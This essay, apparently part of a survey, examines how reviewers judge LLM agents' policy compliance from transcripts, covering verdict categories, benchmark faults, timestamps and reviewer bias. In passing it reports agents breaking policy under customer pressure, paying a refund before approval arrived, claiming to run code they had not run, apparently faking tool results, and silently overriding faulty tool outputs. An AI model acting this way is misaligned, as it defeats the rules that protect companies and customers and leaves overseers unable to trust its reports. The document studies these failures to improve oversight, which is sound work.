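The facts that determine whether an action broke policy can be missing from the transcript. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that HR has left there temporarily and restricted to HR and managers. Nothing the agent can see indicates this. Wu and Gong built 60 cases of this kind and 60 harmless counterparts, and ran five models on them. The agents broke policy in 286 of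 300 risky runs. Adding the general rules to the prompt cut this to 122, but the agents still lacked the facts about particular files and people that they needed to apply those rules.

A reviewer who reads only the transcript is missing the same facts as the agent. A text filter limited to visible content caught 40% of the violations in the original runs, while a checker with access to the hidden facts caught 88%. Wu and Gong wrote the checker for the same eight types of violation and gave it complete data, so 88% is close to a best case. In the onboarding example, the right policy verdict is "violated", although it would be unfair to blame the agent.

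### Four policy verdicts

For each rule, a reviewer can reach one of four verdicts:

- Complied: the rule applied, and the evidence shows that the agent kept it.
- Violated: the rule applied, and the evidence shows that the agent broke it.
- Not applicable: the facts show that the rule didn't cover anything in this run.
- Cannot be determined: the rule's text, a permission or a deciding fact is missing, or the text doesn't settle the case.

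A form with only the question "Did the agent break this rule, yes or no?" combines three of these into "no". Suppose an agent has ten rules. It kept four and broke one, three never applied, and the reviewer can't decide about two. The form would show nine "no" answers, or 90% compliance. But at most seven rules applied, so the true rate is between 57% (four of seven, if the agent broke both undecided rules) and 86% (six of seven, if it kept both).

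In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a customer and provoke violations from an airline booking agent with 20 written rules. One rule required the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent booked, held, changed or cancelled anything. A programmed check found no violations of this rule, because the agent almost never took any of those actions. On a yes/no form, this would look like perfect compliance with one of the most serious rules, even though the rule had hardly ever applied.

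Requiring an answer to every checklist item can also penalize an agent for skipping a step it didn't need. For example, an agent that correctly goes straight to a web page's address fails an item on whether it searched for the page.

### Why checking outcomes is not enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody can trust an agent's test score without examining the runs behind it. For policy, the argument goes like this:

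1. An outcome check compares the end result of a run, such as the state of a database, with an expected result.
2. An agent can reach the same end result by keeping the rules, by skipping a required step or by taking a forbidden one.
3. A check that compares only end results gives all of these runs the same score.
4. The score therefore can't show whether the agent kept the rules.
5. People deciding whether to use an agent need to know whether it keeps the rules, so they need evidence about its steps as well.

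There is plenty of evidence that runs that follow the rules and runs that break them can produce the same end result, including the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues counted. Whether they do depends on what the end result includes. If the company's database stored the time of every approval, a check of the final database could catch the late approval in the refund transcript. But the evaluator would then still be checking steps, because the database would contain part of the record of the run.

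The argument also shows only that a good score can hide violations, not that it often does. And not every skipped step is a violation. *Willful Disobedience* describes a customer, Sophia, who suspected that some of her seven flight reservations were duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks, but it never reloaded her bookings to confirm the cancellations. If one had silently failed, she would have received the same message. That is a fair criticism of the process. But the expected check came from a plan that the researchers' tool had generated for the task, and without a written rule requiring the check, skipping it can't support a policy verdict.

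### What the logs showed about τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple harness.

The main measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of five attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has solved a task in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c,5) / C(n,5), the share of all sets of five attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts gets 126/252, or 0.5. This is a strict measure, but a company whose agent will handle the same request many times needs that consistency.

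The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks where the more capable models did relatively badly, since both patterns suggest a faulty test. They wrote a rubric from what they found. Two AI reviewers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then received the policy, the answer key and the transcripts of failed runs, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. People checked the results.

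They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. One task expected the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that met none of the policy's conditions for cancellation.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. In one of these the customer confused the direction of a flight, and in another it cancelled a booking when it should have asked for a certificate.
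- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was wrong. In one task the date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the tool returned.

The score counted the simulated customer's mistakes as the agent's failures, and reviewers can tell whose mistakes they were only by reading the conversations. The nine policy conflicts are more troubling for anyone who uses the score as evidence of compliance, because an agent that followed the written policy failed those tasks, so the score rewarded violations.

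When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half the test, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the same agents had consistently solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks.

This correction could be too generous. The search started from tasks that agents failed, and the rubric covered only failed runs, so neither was designed to find faults that let an agent pass when it shouldn't. However, a team at Amazon separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on the researchers' list. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks (kappa = 0.64). It seems safe to conclude that close to half the tasks were faulty, but the exact size of the correction is less certain.

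The second part of the case study tested whether agents give in to customers who push for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent to break the policy. An AI reviewer looked for runs where the agent gave way and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way. Both models are now old and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the comparison is mainly useful as an example of how agents with similar outcome scores can differ in how well they follow policy.

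The rubric used the label "match" for a violation caused by persuasion and "no match" for everything else, including runs where no policy applied, runs where the agent correctly refused, and runs where it broke the policy without any pressure. These labels were fine for measuring persuasion, but someone who reused them as a record of compliance would count some violations as good behaviour.

### Scoring the steps themselves

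If outcomes are not enough, an evaluator can score the steps directly. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried this on research tasks in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper in the Findings of EACL 2026. They wrote a checklist for each task, with questions such as whether the agent used a search tool or calculated a sum with code. An AI reviewer read the whole transcript and answered yes or no to each question. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and a weighted version penalises riskier omissions more.

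The study covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark, with 99 checklist questions, and five new tasks with 34. The weighted scores and accuracy were:

| Model running the agent | Compliance, GAIA | Accuracy, GAIA | Compliance, new tasks | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 33.3% | 79.6% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3% | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40% |

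On GAIA, o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini but much less compliant. One of the new tasks shows how accuracy and compliance can differ. Agents had to find the total points that drivers over 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but did the final sum without the required code tool, and scored 84 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini followed almost every step and scored 97, but got the answer wrong. The o3-mini agent skipped the race calendar, picked the wrong race and reported running code that it had not run. It scored 25.

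With only five tasks, one answer changes accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. The more useful finding is that compliance can be high when accuracy is low, and vice versa. GPT-4.1, as the AI reviewer, agreed with people on over 95% of the checklist questions, but those questions were deliberately factual, and agreement may be lower on rules that need interpretation. A checklist like this measures whether the agent took the steps that the checklist's writers recommend, so it supports a policy verdict only if the agent had been given those steps as rules.

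### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that better tests would make reading logs unnecessary. They reply that agents will find shortcuts that no designer foresaw. This is convincing for open-ended tasks, but less so for a narrow rule like refund approval, which a designer can easily anticipate. Even then, a test of that rule has to check the order of the tool calls, which is itself a small piece of log analysis. Finding out which half of τ-Bench Airline needed repair also required logs.

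Rules about steps exist for the cases that go wrong, so breaking one matters even when the outcome is good. The supervisor in event 6 happened to say yes, but if they had refused, the money would already have gone. Others may object that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has shown ability, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate the route. The researchers reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it matters whether a success would survive a change of circumstances. That is a good answer for benchmarks, but a company reviewing real refunds has nothing left to predict, so the purpose of the rule is the better answer there. The objection is reasonable where a rule protects nobody, but that is a reason to repeal the rule.

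The last objection is that log analysis has the same weaknesses as the tests it is meant to check. At scale, it relies on AI reviewers and complicated rubrics that also need checking, and it costs money that could pay for more test runs. The researchers reply that an imperfect signal is still valuable, that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is easier than acting over thousands of steps, and that a few readings cost less than additional test runs.

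This is the weakest of their replies. In their own case study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, and the manual check confirmed 23 of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the check confirmed 24. Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks, so they were good at showing people where to look, but about a third of their flags were wrong. The researchers give no figures for their argument about cost, and they concede elsewhere that doing log analysis well takes considerable time and money. Their reply justifies using AI reviewers as a first filter, with people checking the results, but it doesn't justify replacing those people.

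### Hard cases

In the cases so far, the rule was clear and the reviewer only needed enough evidence to apply it. The following cases are hard to judge even with a complete record.

Sometimes the rule itself is ambiguous. In a τ³-bench run that Hua and colleagues describe, a customer moved five reservations from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The policy didn't specify what should happen to bags already on a booking. The programmed check required the extra bags to become chargeable and flagged a violation, but the labellers did not. Kirgis and colleagues' rubric counts minor deviations as compliant when the policy is ambiguous. That gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, which makes sense in a search for faulty tests. In an audit, "cannot be determined" is a better verdict, because it alerts the policy's owner to the gap. Somebody has to amend the rule, since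 more evidence about the run won't resolve the ambiguity.

An agent's instructions can contain rules that conflict. Kirgis and colleagues mention an evaluation where the benchmark's prompt asked the agent to abstain, while the harness's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. If the instructions give one rule priority, the reviewer applies that rule and marks the other as not applicable. If they don't, any action breaks one of the rules, and recording a violation would blame the agent for its operator's mistake. The reviewer can instead mark both rules "cannot be determined" and note the conflict. The agent may still deserve criticism in the process verdict if it could have asked which rule to follow and didn't.

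After cancelling Sophia's flights, the agent told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense". This broke the airline's rule against subjective comments, though it probably harmed no one. If reviewers let such violations pass, the verdict would depend on each reviewer's tolerance. Reviewers can avoid this by recording severity separately. Mishra and colleagues give each rule a weight, from 0.5 for failing to mention an upgrade to 4 for acting without confirmation. The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but they let a reader ignore trivial violations without losing them from the record.

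An agent can follow the text of a rule and still defeat its purpose. The agent in the refund transcript would have done this if it had made two payments of $120, neither of which needed approval, under a policy that applies to each payment separately. The policy verdict should then be "complied", because a reviewer who enforces unwritten purposes is making up rules that the agent never received. The process verdict can still be bad, and the company should close the gap by limiting the total refund per booking. An agent can also break the text of a rule without defeating its purpose. In one of the runs that Hua and colleagues discuss, an agent reread a document several times around a single edit, which exceeded a cap on identical requests meant for agents stuck in a loop. Three AI reviewers let this pass, but the human labellers counted it as a violation.

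Users sometimes give a permission that the policy doesn't recognise. In event 3 of the refund transcript, the customer confirms the request, but a customer's confirmation can't replace a supervisor's approval. Likewise, the user who asked the agent to share the onboarding folder had no authority to release a document restricted to HR and managers. Both are violations despite the user's clear consent. It helps to ask whom the rule protects. A rule that the agent must confirm a purchase protects the customer, who can reasonably waive it, whereas a rule about HR documents protects other people. Hua and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a policy told the agent to read a file's contents before sharing it outside the company. A user named a file and asked the agent to share it with an outside colleague, and the agent did so without opening it. The AI reviewers saw no violation because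 the user had chosen the file. But if the rule is meant to protect the company, the user's choice doesn't establish that the agent complied, and the policy should specify who can waive the rule.

### How well people agree on violations

Several recent datasets include human labels of policy violations in agent runs. They differ in how much each person had to judge at once:

| Source | What people judged | Labelling rule | Agreement |
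|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 208 instances of four airline rules, from 85 conversations | Violation or no violation, against the text of one rule | 99.5% between two people, kappa 0.985 |
| Hua and colleagues | 30 runs of office tasks from a benchmark called ClawsBench | Whether the run broke the agent's policy, which has ten rules | 90% between two people, kappa 0.52 |
| Wu and Gong | 600 runs | Violation or safe, judged on what the agent actually did | 94.7% with the labels expected from the design of each case |

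*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) adds a much larger set, PolicyGuardBench, with 60,000 pairs, each made up of a run and a policy. An automatic process labelled the pairs, and people who relabelled 287 of them agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. The disagreements came mainly from ambiguous policies and from runs that required specialist knowledge to interpret.

The near-perfect agreement in the airline study is encouraging but probably higher than other reviewers would reach. Both labellers helped write the study, and they judged one rule at a time. The ClawsBench labellers had to check a whole run against ten rules. Violations were also rare, which lowers kappa, and their kappa of 0.52 is imprecise because it comes from only 30 runs. The comparison suggests that reviewers will be more consistent if they judge each rule separately, though no study here tested this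 directly.

Wu and Gong changed 32 of their 600 labels after reading the runs. In 14 runs the agent avoided the violation the case was designed to provoke, and in 18 it committed a violation in a case meant to be safe. Labels based only on the task would have been wrong for all 32.

The airline study and the 600-run study didn't let people record that they couldn't decide, so the high agreement in these datasets doesn't show how often an ordinary transcript contains enough evidence to judge policy compliance.

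## Time and order in the record

The policy verdict on the refund transcript depends on a fact about time: the agent paid before the approval arrived. Times in a transcript can tell a reviewer four different things:

- Order, or which event came first. The agent issued the refund at 10:02:09, and the approval came back 91 seconds later, at 10:03:40.
- Duration, or how long something took. The approval took 95 seconds from request to answer.
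- Concurrency, or what was going on at the same time. The request for approval was still open when the agent paid.
- Knowledge at the time, or what the agent could have known when it acted. At 10:02:09 it had the fare and the customer's confirmation, but no answer from the supervisor.

A display can show the order of events without showing how long they took. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents a tool that draws each interaction in a coding agent's run as a rectangle, ordered from left to right. The paper calls this a timeline but states that it doesn't represent elapsed time or duration. The display may be enough to compare how two runs approached the same task, but a 91-second gap would look the same as a 91-millisecond gap.

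### One run, two displays

Suppose an interface prints each tool call next to its result:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_booking` | refundable fare, $240 |
| `request_approval` | granted |
| `issue_refund(240)` | success |

Every entry in this table is true. But a reviewer who reads down the page finds "granted" above the refund and will probably conclude that the agent had permission. The interface has placed the answer where the agent asked the question, which is 95 seconds too early. Here is the same run with the calls and results in order of time:

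| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | the agent requests approval |
| 10:02:09 | the agent issues the $240 refund, which succeeds |
| 10:03:40 | the approval comes back: "granted" |

Printing each tool call with its result is useful because a reviewer needs both to judge the call. This layout obscures the order of events, and can hide a violation, only when the agent does something else between a call and its result. An interface could keep the grouping, print the time of each call and each result, and mark any result that arrived after a later call had started.

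No published experiment seems to vary the timing information shown to people reviewing agents. The nearest studies compare whole displays. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) showed 20 people runs by coding agents, either as a visualisation or as the tool's ordinary terminal output. *AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight people questions about agent runs, including how the agent had spent its time, but the two interfaces it compared contained the same categories of information. *ReTrace* (2025) tests a sequential timeline against plain text, but for a model's reasoning rather than an agent's tool calls. A fairly simple direct test would take runs where the approval arrived on time and runs where it arrived late, show them to reviewers in both formats, and measure how many late approvals they catch and how many sound runs they pass.

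### What the harness has to store

To show that the agent complied, a reviewer has to establish that the result containing the approval arrived before the agent sent the refund call. The harness therefore has to store both the time each call was sent and the time its result arrived.

If the harness stored only the times of calls, the reviewer would see an approval request at 10:02:05 and a refund at 10:02:09, but couldn't tell whether the approval arrived before the agent sent the refund. The times of results alone would reveal the violation in this case, but they couldn't show that an agent had complied. For example, if an approval arrived at 10:02:08 and the refund tool reported success at 10:02:12, the agent might have sent the refund at 10:02:10, with permission, or at 10:02:06, without it.

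The times also have to come from one clock, or from clocks whose error the reviewer knows. If the approval system timestamps its own answers and its clock is two minutes slow, the approval appears at 10:01:40, before the agent asked for it, and the reviewer can see that something is wrong. If the clock were only 93 seconds slow, the approval would appear at 10:02:07, between the request and the refund, and nothing would look wrong. In general, two times from different clocks establish an order only if the gap between them is larger than the clocks' possible errors added together.

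Each result needs an identifier that links it to its tool call. An agent handling two refunds may have two requests for approval open at once. If "granted" arrives at 10:02:07 without an identifier, the reviewer can't tell which refund the supervisor approved.

Investigators sometimes have to work without times for individual actions. For the Hugging Face incident, METR had transcripts with only approximate start and end times. It looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the other messages evenly between those points. METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% of estimates were within about a minute.

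METR notes on its charts that the times "may have some small error". However, the test of these estimates favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. A one-minute error hardly matters on a chart of activity per hour, but in the refund transcript, two such errors in opposite directions would be enough to make the approval appear to come before the payment. Within a single transcript, the order of messages usually shows which event came first, but METR also had to compare agents with one another. It found that several agents had apparently faked a tool result before the agent whose method spread, and it couldn't rule out that inaccurate times had produced this order.

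### Overlapping calls and what the agent knew

Some harnesses let an agent send several tool calls in one message, then run the calls in parallel. If two calls overlap, meaning each starts before the other has finished, the agent can't have used the result of either one to write the other. If the agent had put `request_approval` and `issue_refund` in the same message, a reviewer could tell without timestamps that it hadn't waited for an answer.

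Overlapping calls are usually harmless if they only read data. When two calls change the same thing, the final state can depend on which change took effect last, and the order in which the agent listed the calls doesn't show which one that was. For example, two subagents might both update a customer's address. A reviewer who finds the old address in the database needs the times of both changes to learn whether one subagent overwrote the other's work.

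An event can also happen before the agent can know about it. Suppose the supervisor had clicked "approve" at 10:02:07, but a slow queue delayed the answer until 10:03:40. The approval would then have come before the payment, so the policy verdict would be "complied". The process verdict would still be bad, because the agent paid without knowing about the approval. To reach both verdicts, the reviewer needs to see when the supervisor decided and when the answer arrived.

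A result can reach the harness while the model is writing its next call. The result's timestamp is then earlier than the call's, although the model wrote the call without the result. The best evidence of what the agent knew is therefore the exact input the harness gave the model before each call. If the harness hasn't kept that input, reviewers can use clock times instead.

### What durations can show

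A result that comes back too quickly may mean that a check never ran. If a test suite usually takes four minutes and reports success after half a second, the agent probably didn't run the tests it was supposed to. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent appeared to run a command that included a pause, but the result came back at once because the command had never run. METR's transcripts recorded no time for this action, though the agent commented on the speed in its reasoning. If the harness had stored separate times for calls and results, a program could have searched all the transcripts for similar cases.

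A quick result can also be innocent, since the tool may have saved the answer from an earlier run, or the agent may have had good reason to run only one test. The reviewer needs to know how long the tool normally takes, and should treat an unusual duration as a reason to check the arguments and the full result.

Timeouts are easy to misread because the action may still have gone through. If the harness waits 30 seconds for `issue_refund` and then reports an error, the recorded duration shows only when the harness stopped waiting. The payment provider may have paid the customer at second 31. If the agent treats the error as a failure and retries, it could pay the customer twice. The transcript would show one failed refund and one successful one, so a reviewer would need the provider's ledger to see both payments.

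A limit can also end a run before the agent has finished. If the harness had stopped the refund run at 10:03:00, the transcript would contain a payment, an unanswered request for approval and no message to the customer. A reviewer who didn't know about the limit might conclude that the supervisor never replied and that the agent had hidden the refund. So the record should include the reason a run ended. (Some tests also score such runs as failures.)

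When the record doesn't show why a run ended, comparing its end time with those of other runs can help. METR found that many of the agents in the incident stopped at the same time early on 12 July, although they came from two batches with different start times. So many agents are unlikely to have chosen the same moment independently. A fixed time limit for each run doesn't fit well either, since it would have ended the two batches at different times. METR doesn't know the cause.

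Long durations are even less informative. The request may have waited in a queue for most of the 95 seconds before the supervisor approved it, so the delay doesn't show how long the supervisor spent reading it. A long gap between two of the agent's steps may also come from a busy server rather than more reasoning.

### Reviewers who know how the run ended

A reviewer with accurate times can work out what the agent knew at each step. But the reviewer also knows how the run ended, which can bias their judgment. People may rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out (outcome bias), and knowing what happened can make it seem more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

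Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 higher after a success.

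The students had the same information about the odds as the doctor, so the outcome gave them no reason to think the doctor had misjudged the risk. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. This probably made the measured effect smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. They registered their main predictions and analyses in advance. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought they should take the outcome into account, but even the 44 who thought they shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Since many people don't regard using the outcome as a mistake, reviewers need an explicit instruction to ignore it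 when judging a decision, though the instruction alone is unlikely to be enough.

Experienced reviewers show the same bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to score written cases from 1 to 10. In both versions of each case, the trainee failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average score was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark was 6, so the average score was a pass only when the patient recovered.

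The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the cases again, but this didn't change the result. About 97% of the points in their feedback were about the trainee's process. A reviewer's written reasons can therefore be entirely about the agent's steps even when the outcome has influenced the verdict.

None of these experiments included a version without an outcome, so they can't show whether failures lower ratings or successes raise them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, did include one. They gave four written cases to 191 Dutch doctors and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. The table gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases, with the quality that the researchers had assigned to each case beforehand:

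| Case and assigned quality | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The outcome made no significant difference in the fourth case, where the care was excellent. In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome made good care look inadequate. In the chest pain case, a good outcome seems to have made poor care look better, although the uncertainty ranges for 8% and 24% overlap slightly. The doctors also showed hindsight bias. They put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 15% when they didn't know the outcome and 32% when they knew it had been bad.

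The chest pain result is more relevant to the refund transcript. The supervisor said yes, the customer got the right amount, and nobody lost money, so a reviewer may be inclined to forgive the early payment. If the supervisor had refused, the same reviewer might judge the agent harshly for the same call. Reading an account of someone's steps and rating them is close to what a transcript reviewer does, though these studies all had people judging other people's decisions, and reviewers may treat software differently.

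### Judging a step from the record up to that step

Reviewers can avoid much of this bias by judging a step before they read what came next. In the refund transcript, the reviewer would stop at the refund call, with everything after it hidden. They would see a $240 refund, a rule that requires approval and an approval request with no answer yet. They would record that the process was bad before reading that approval was granted 91 seconds later.

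The experiment by Plaum and colleagues offers some support for this, since hiding the outcome removed the effect of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case. It's less clear that hiding the outcome helped in the trauma case, where the care was below average and more doctors called it adequate when they didn't know the outcome than when they knew it was bad.

A reviewer who stops reading early can miss later events that reveal what a step did. Suppose the agent had looked up the wrong customer's booking in event 2 and found a plausible fare. A reviewer who stopped there might notice nothing. If the customer later complained that the amount was wrong, the reviewer would have a reason to compare the booking reference with the one in the request. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair, indirect evidence about a decision when the person deciding had information that the judge lacks.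 This applies to any transcript with missing reasoning or truncated results, because a bad outcome may be the only hint that the agent ignored a warning.

The reviewer therefore needs a second pass over the whole record. In that pass, they can use later events to correct their view of what the agent did and what information it had, but they shouldn't expect the agent to have foreseen those events. Knowing how the run ended is mainly a risk to the process verdict, since the outcome verdict depends on the whole record and the policy verdict can depend on facts that emerge later, such as a document turning out to be restricted.

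Two passes take longer, and reviewers cannot stop at every step of a run with hundreds of tool calls. A person who knows the ending will tend to choose the steps that led to it. A fixed rule, such as stopping before every payment, deletion or message to an outsider, avoids this. The rule will miss steps whose importance becomes clear only later, so reviewers still have to look for those in the second pass.

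## Automatic labels and reviewer agreement

A label beside a transcript can influence a reviewer before they read any steps, as knowing the outcome can. Suppose a scanner marks a run "approved" whenever the transcript contains a refund and the word "granted". The refund transcript gets this label, which is correct under the scanner's rule, but the rule doesn't check whether the approval came before the payment.

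The value of an automatic label depends on how closely the scanner's criterion matches the reviewer's question and how reliably the scanner applies it. Researchers usually test labels by comparing them with people's judgements. That works only if people agree with one another, and on some questions about agent runs they barely do.

### A calculator with planted errors

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested labels on runs where they knew what had happened. Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator, and the researchers corrupted each of its results with a probability of 0.15. A whole number could be off by one or two, or have two neighbouring digits swapped. The researchers told the agents to use the calculator but did not warn them that it could be wrong. After a pilot with 30 problems, the main study gave each of eight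 models 500 problems twice, producing up to 1,000 transcripts per model.

The harness stored the true result of every calculation as well as the one the agent received. The researchers could then compare what happened with the labels that simple programs attached:

- "Correct" means that the final answer matches the answer key.
- "Verified" means that the agent sent the calculator an expression it had already sent in an earlier step.
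- "Replaced" means that the true value turns up in the steps after a wrong result. If the wrong value reaches the final answer, or turns up without the true one, the label is "used". If neither value turns up, it is "inconclusive".

One pilot run by Claude Opus 4.8 went like this:

1. The agent asks the calculator for 2 × 3.
2. The calculator returns 5.
3. The agent carries on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy.
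4. The agent's final answer is correct.

This run is labeled "correct" and "replaced", but not "verified". Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. The labels are all accurate under their rules, but a reviewer could easily take the missing "verified" label to mean that the agent accepted the tool's result, when the agent had replaced it. A reviewer who sees only "correct" has no reason to suspect the calculator.

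The outcome verdict on this run is good, but the process verdict is arguable. The agent got the right answer by doing the arithmetic itself, but it didn't report the fault, so the next agent will use the same broken calculator. This would be more worrying if the tool returned a bank balance and the agent used its own figure instead without saying so. Adeniji and colleagues raise this concern about sensors, laboratory results and financial records, though they didn't test any of these.

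Silent overrides occurred with every model. Among errors not labelled "inconclusive", they made up 10% for nemotron-3-ultra, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% for Mistral-Large-3. These shares are approximate, because the program counts an override as silent when it finds none of a set list of phrases. Two people judged 60 cases without seeing the program's flags. Of the flagged cases they could decide, one confirmed 87% and the other 75%. By their judgements, the program missed between 29% and 50% of the silent overrides.

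The models differed greatly in how much they relied on the calculator. Llama-3.1-70B never repeated a calculation and used the wrong result in 63% of decidable cases, compared with 3% for Gemma-4-31B. When the first result in a run was wrong, Llama's accuracy fell from 77% to 24%, while Gemma's fell from 95% to 90%.

The researchers compared runs by their first result because agents that get stuck make more calls, and so receive more wrong results. By this comparison, errors lowered nemotron-3-ultra's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Comparing all runs that contained an error with all runs that didn't would have given a misleading figure of about 26 points, even with every run labeled correctly.

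### When the agent can't work out the answer itself

A language model can calculate 2 × 3 without a calculator. Adeniji and colleagues tested what happens when a model has no such fallback by giving five models 280 chemistry questions. The agents had to search for molecules, retrieve stored properties such as energies, and do arithmetic with the same calculator. Each tool returned a wrong result with a probability of 0.15.

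The agents almost always accepted retrieved values, using the wrong value in 681 of 702 decidable cases (97%) and repeating a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first retrieved value was wrong, every model's accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%.

The same five models also used wrong calculator results more often on the chemistry questions (63% of cases) than on the arithmetic problems (11% of decidable cases). Three of them repeated the faulty calculation 41–70% of the time on the arithmetic problems, but none did on the chemistry questions. The chemistry questions had longer numbers and a different form of error, so the researchers claim only the direction of the change, not its size. Even so, a company that measured how often its agent checks results on easy tasks would learn little about how often it checks on hard ones.

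Adeniji and colleagues describe the lack of checking in chemistry as a structural limit rather than a lapse, because the agents had nothing to compare a retrieved energy with. That seems slightly generous, since each call to the tool had an independent chance of error. A second lookup would have returned the right value about 85% of the time and exposed most of the faults. But the agents had no hint that they needed one. The missing "verified" label doesn't show whether an agent ignored a warning or never had a reason to check.

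### How far people agreed with the labels

One of the three researchers also reviewed 90 of the pilot transcripts. The reviewer's judgements matched every comparable label for correctness and for recovery from an error. The "verified" label matched the reviewer's judgement in 67 of 81 runs (83%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

Kappa is so much lower because checking was rare. The reviewer found it in only 6 of the 81 runs, so a program that never applied the label would have matched the reviewer in 75 runs, compared with 67 for the actual program. The program marked 16 runs as verified, and the reviewer agreed with 4 of them. In most of the other 12, the agent was stuck in a loop, repeating a calculation without checking anything. The program also missed 2 runs in which the reviewer did find a check.

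The reviewer chose the transcripts, partly by following the programs' flags, and so probably read more than the usual share of difficult ones, which would lower agreement. But the labels were visible throughout, and for 67 of the 90 transcripts the reviewer confirmed all of them in one step instead of answering each question. Both of these would raise agreement.

The two counts of 67 may well cover the same runs. If every one-step confirmation included the "verified" label, all the agreement on that label came from those confirmations, and the reviewer disagreed with it in all 14 runs where they answered separately. The review would then contain no case in which a person worked out the answer and arrived at the same label. The label could still be right in some runs, since a reviewer who accepts everything has no need to answer separately.

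Adeniji and colleagues gave 40 randomly chosen pilot transcripts to two annotators who saw no labels. The annotators agreed with each other on every final answer, and on recovery in all 20 runs where both could judge it. They agreed on whether the agent had verified a result in 30 of 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.29. Their kappas with the program were 0.28 and −0.18, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

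The annotators had more help than most reviewers get, because their copies included the answer key and marked every faulty result with its true value. They still disagreed about what counts as verification. To judge whether a run contained a check, they had to decide whether a repeated call in a loop counts, or a sum redone in a different form. Human judgement is a reliable standard for the "correct" label on these tasks, but "verified" needs a better definition before anyone can say how accurately the program applies it.

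Forty transcripts are too few to establish how badly people disagree. By the usual approximate formula, the 95% interval around that 0.29 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which covers everything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. The sample also can't show whether two other annotators, or the same two with a page of examples, would have done better. And because all the tasks were arithmetic, it is no guide to how people would judge checks in coding or customer service. (The match between this 0.29 and the first reviewer's 0.29 is a coincidence. One measures agreement between two people, the other between a person and a program.)

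### Anchoring on a displayed verdict

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who reads "verified" before opening a transcript may look for a passage that supports the label and stop there. A review form can make this worse if accepting every label takes one click but disputing one means answering several questions, because this gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree.

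*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on labels suggested by a language model. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and the paper does not establish whether specialists would be less influenced by the suggestions.

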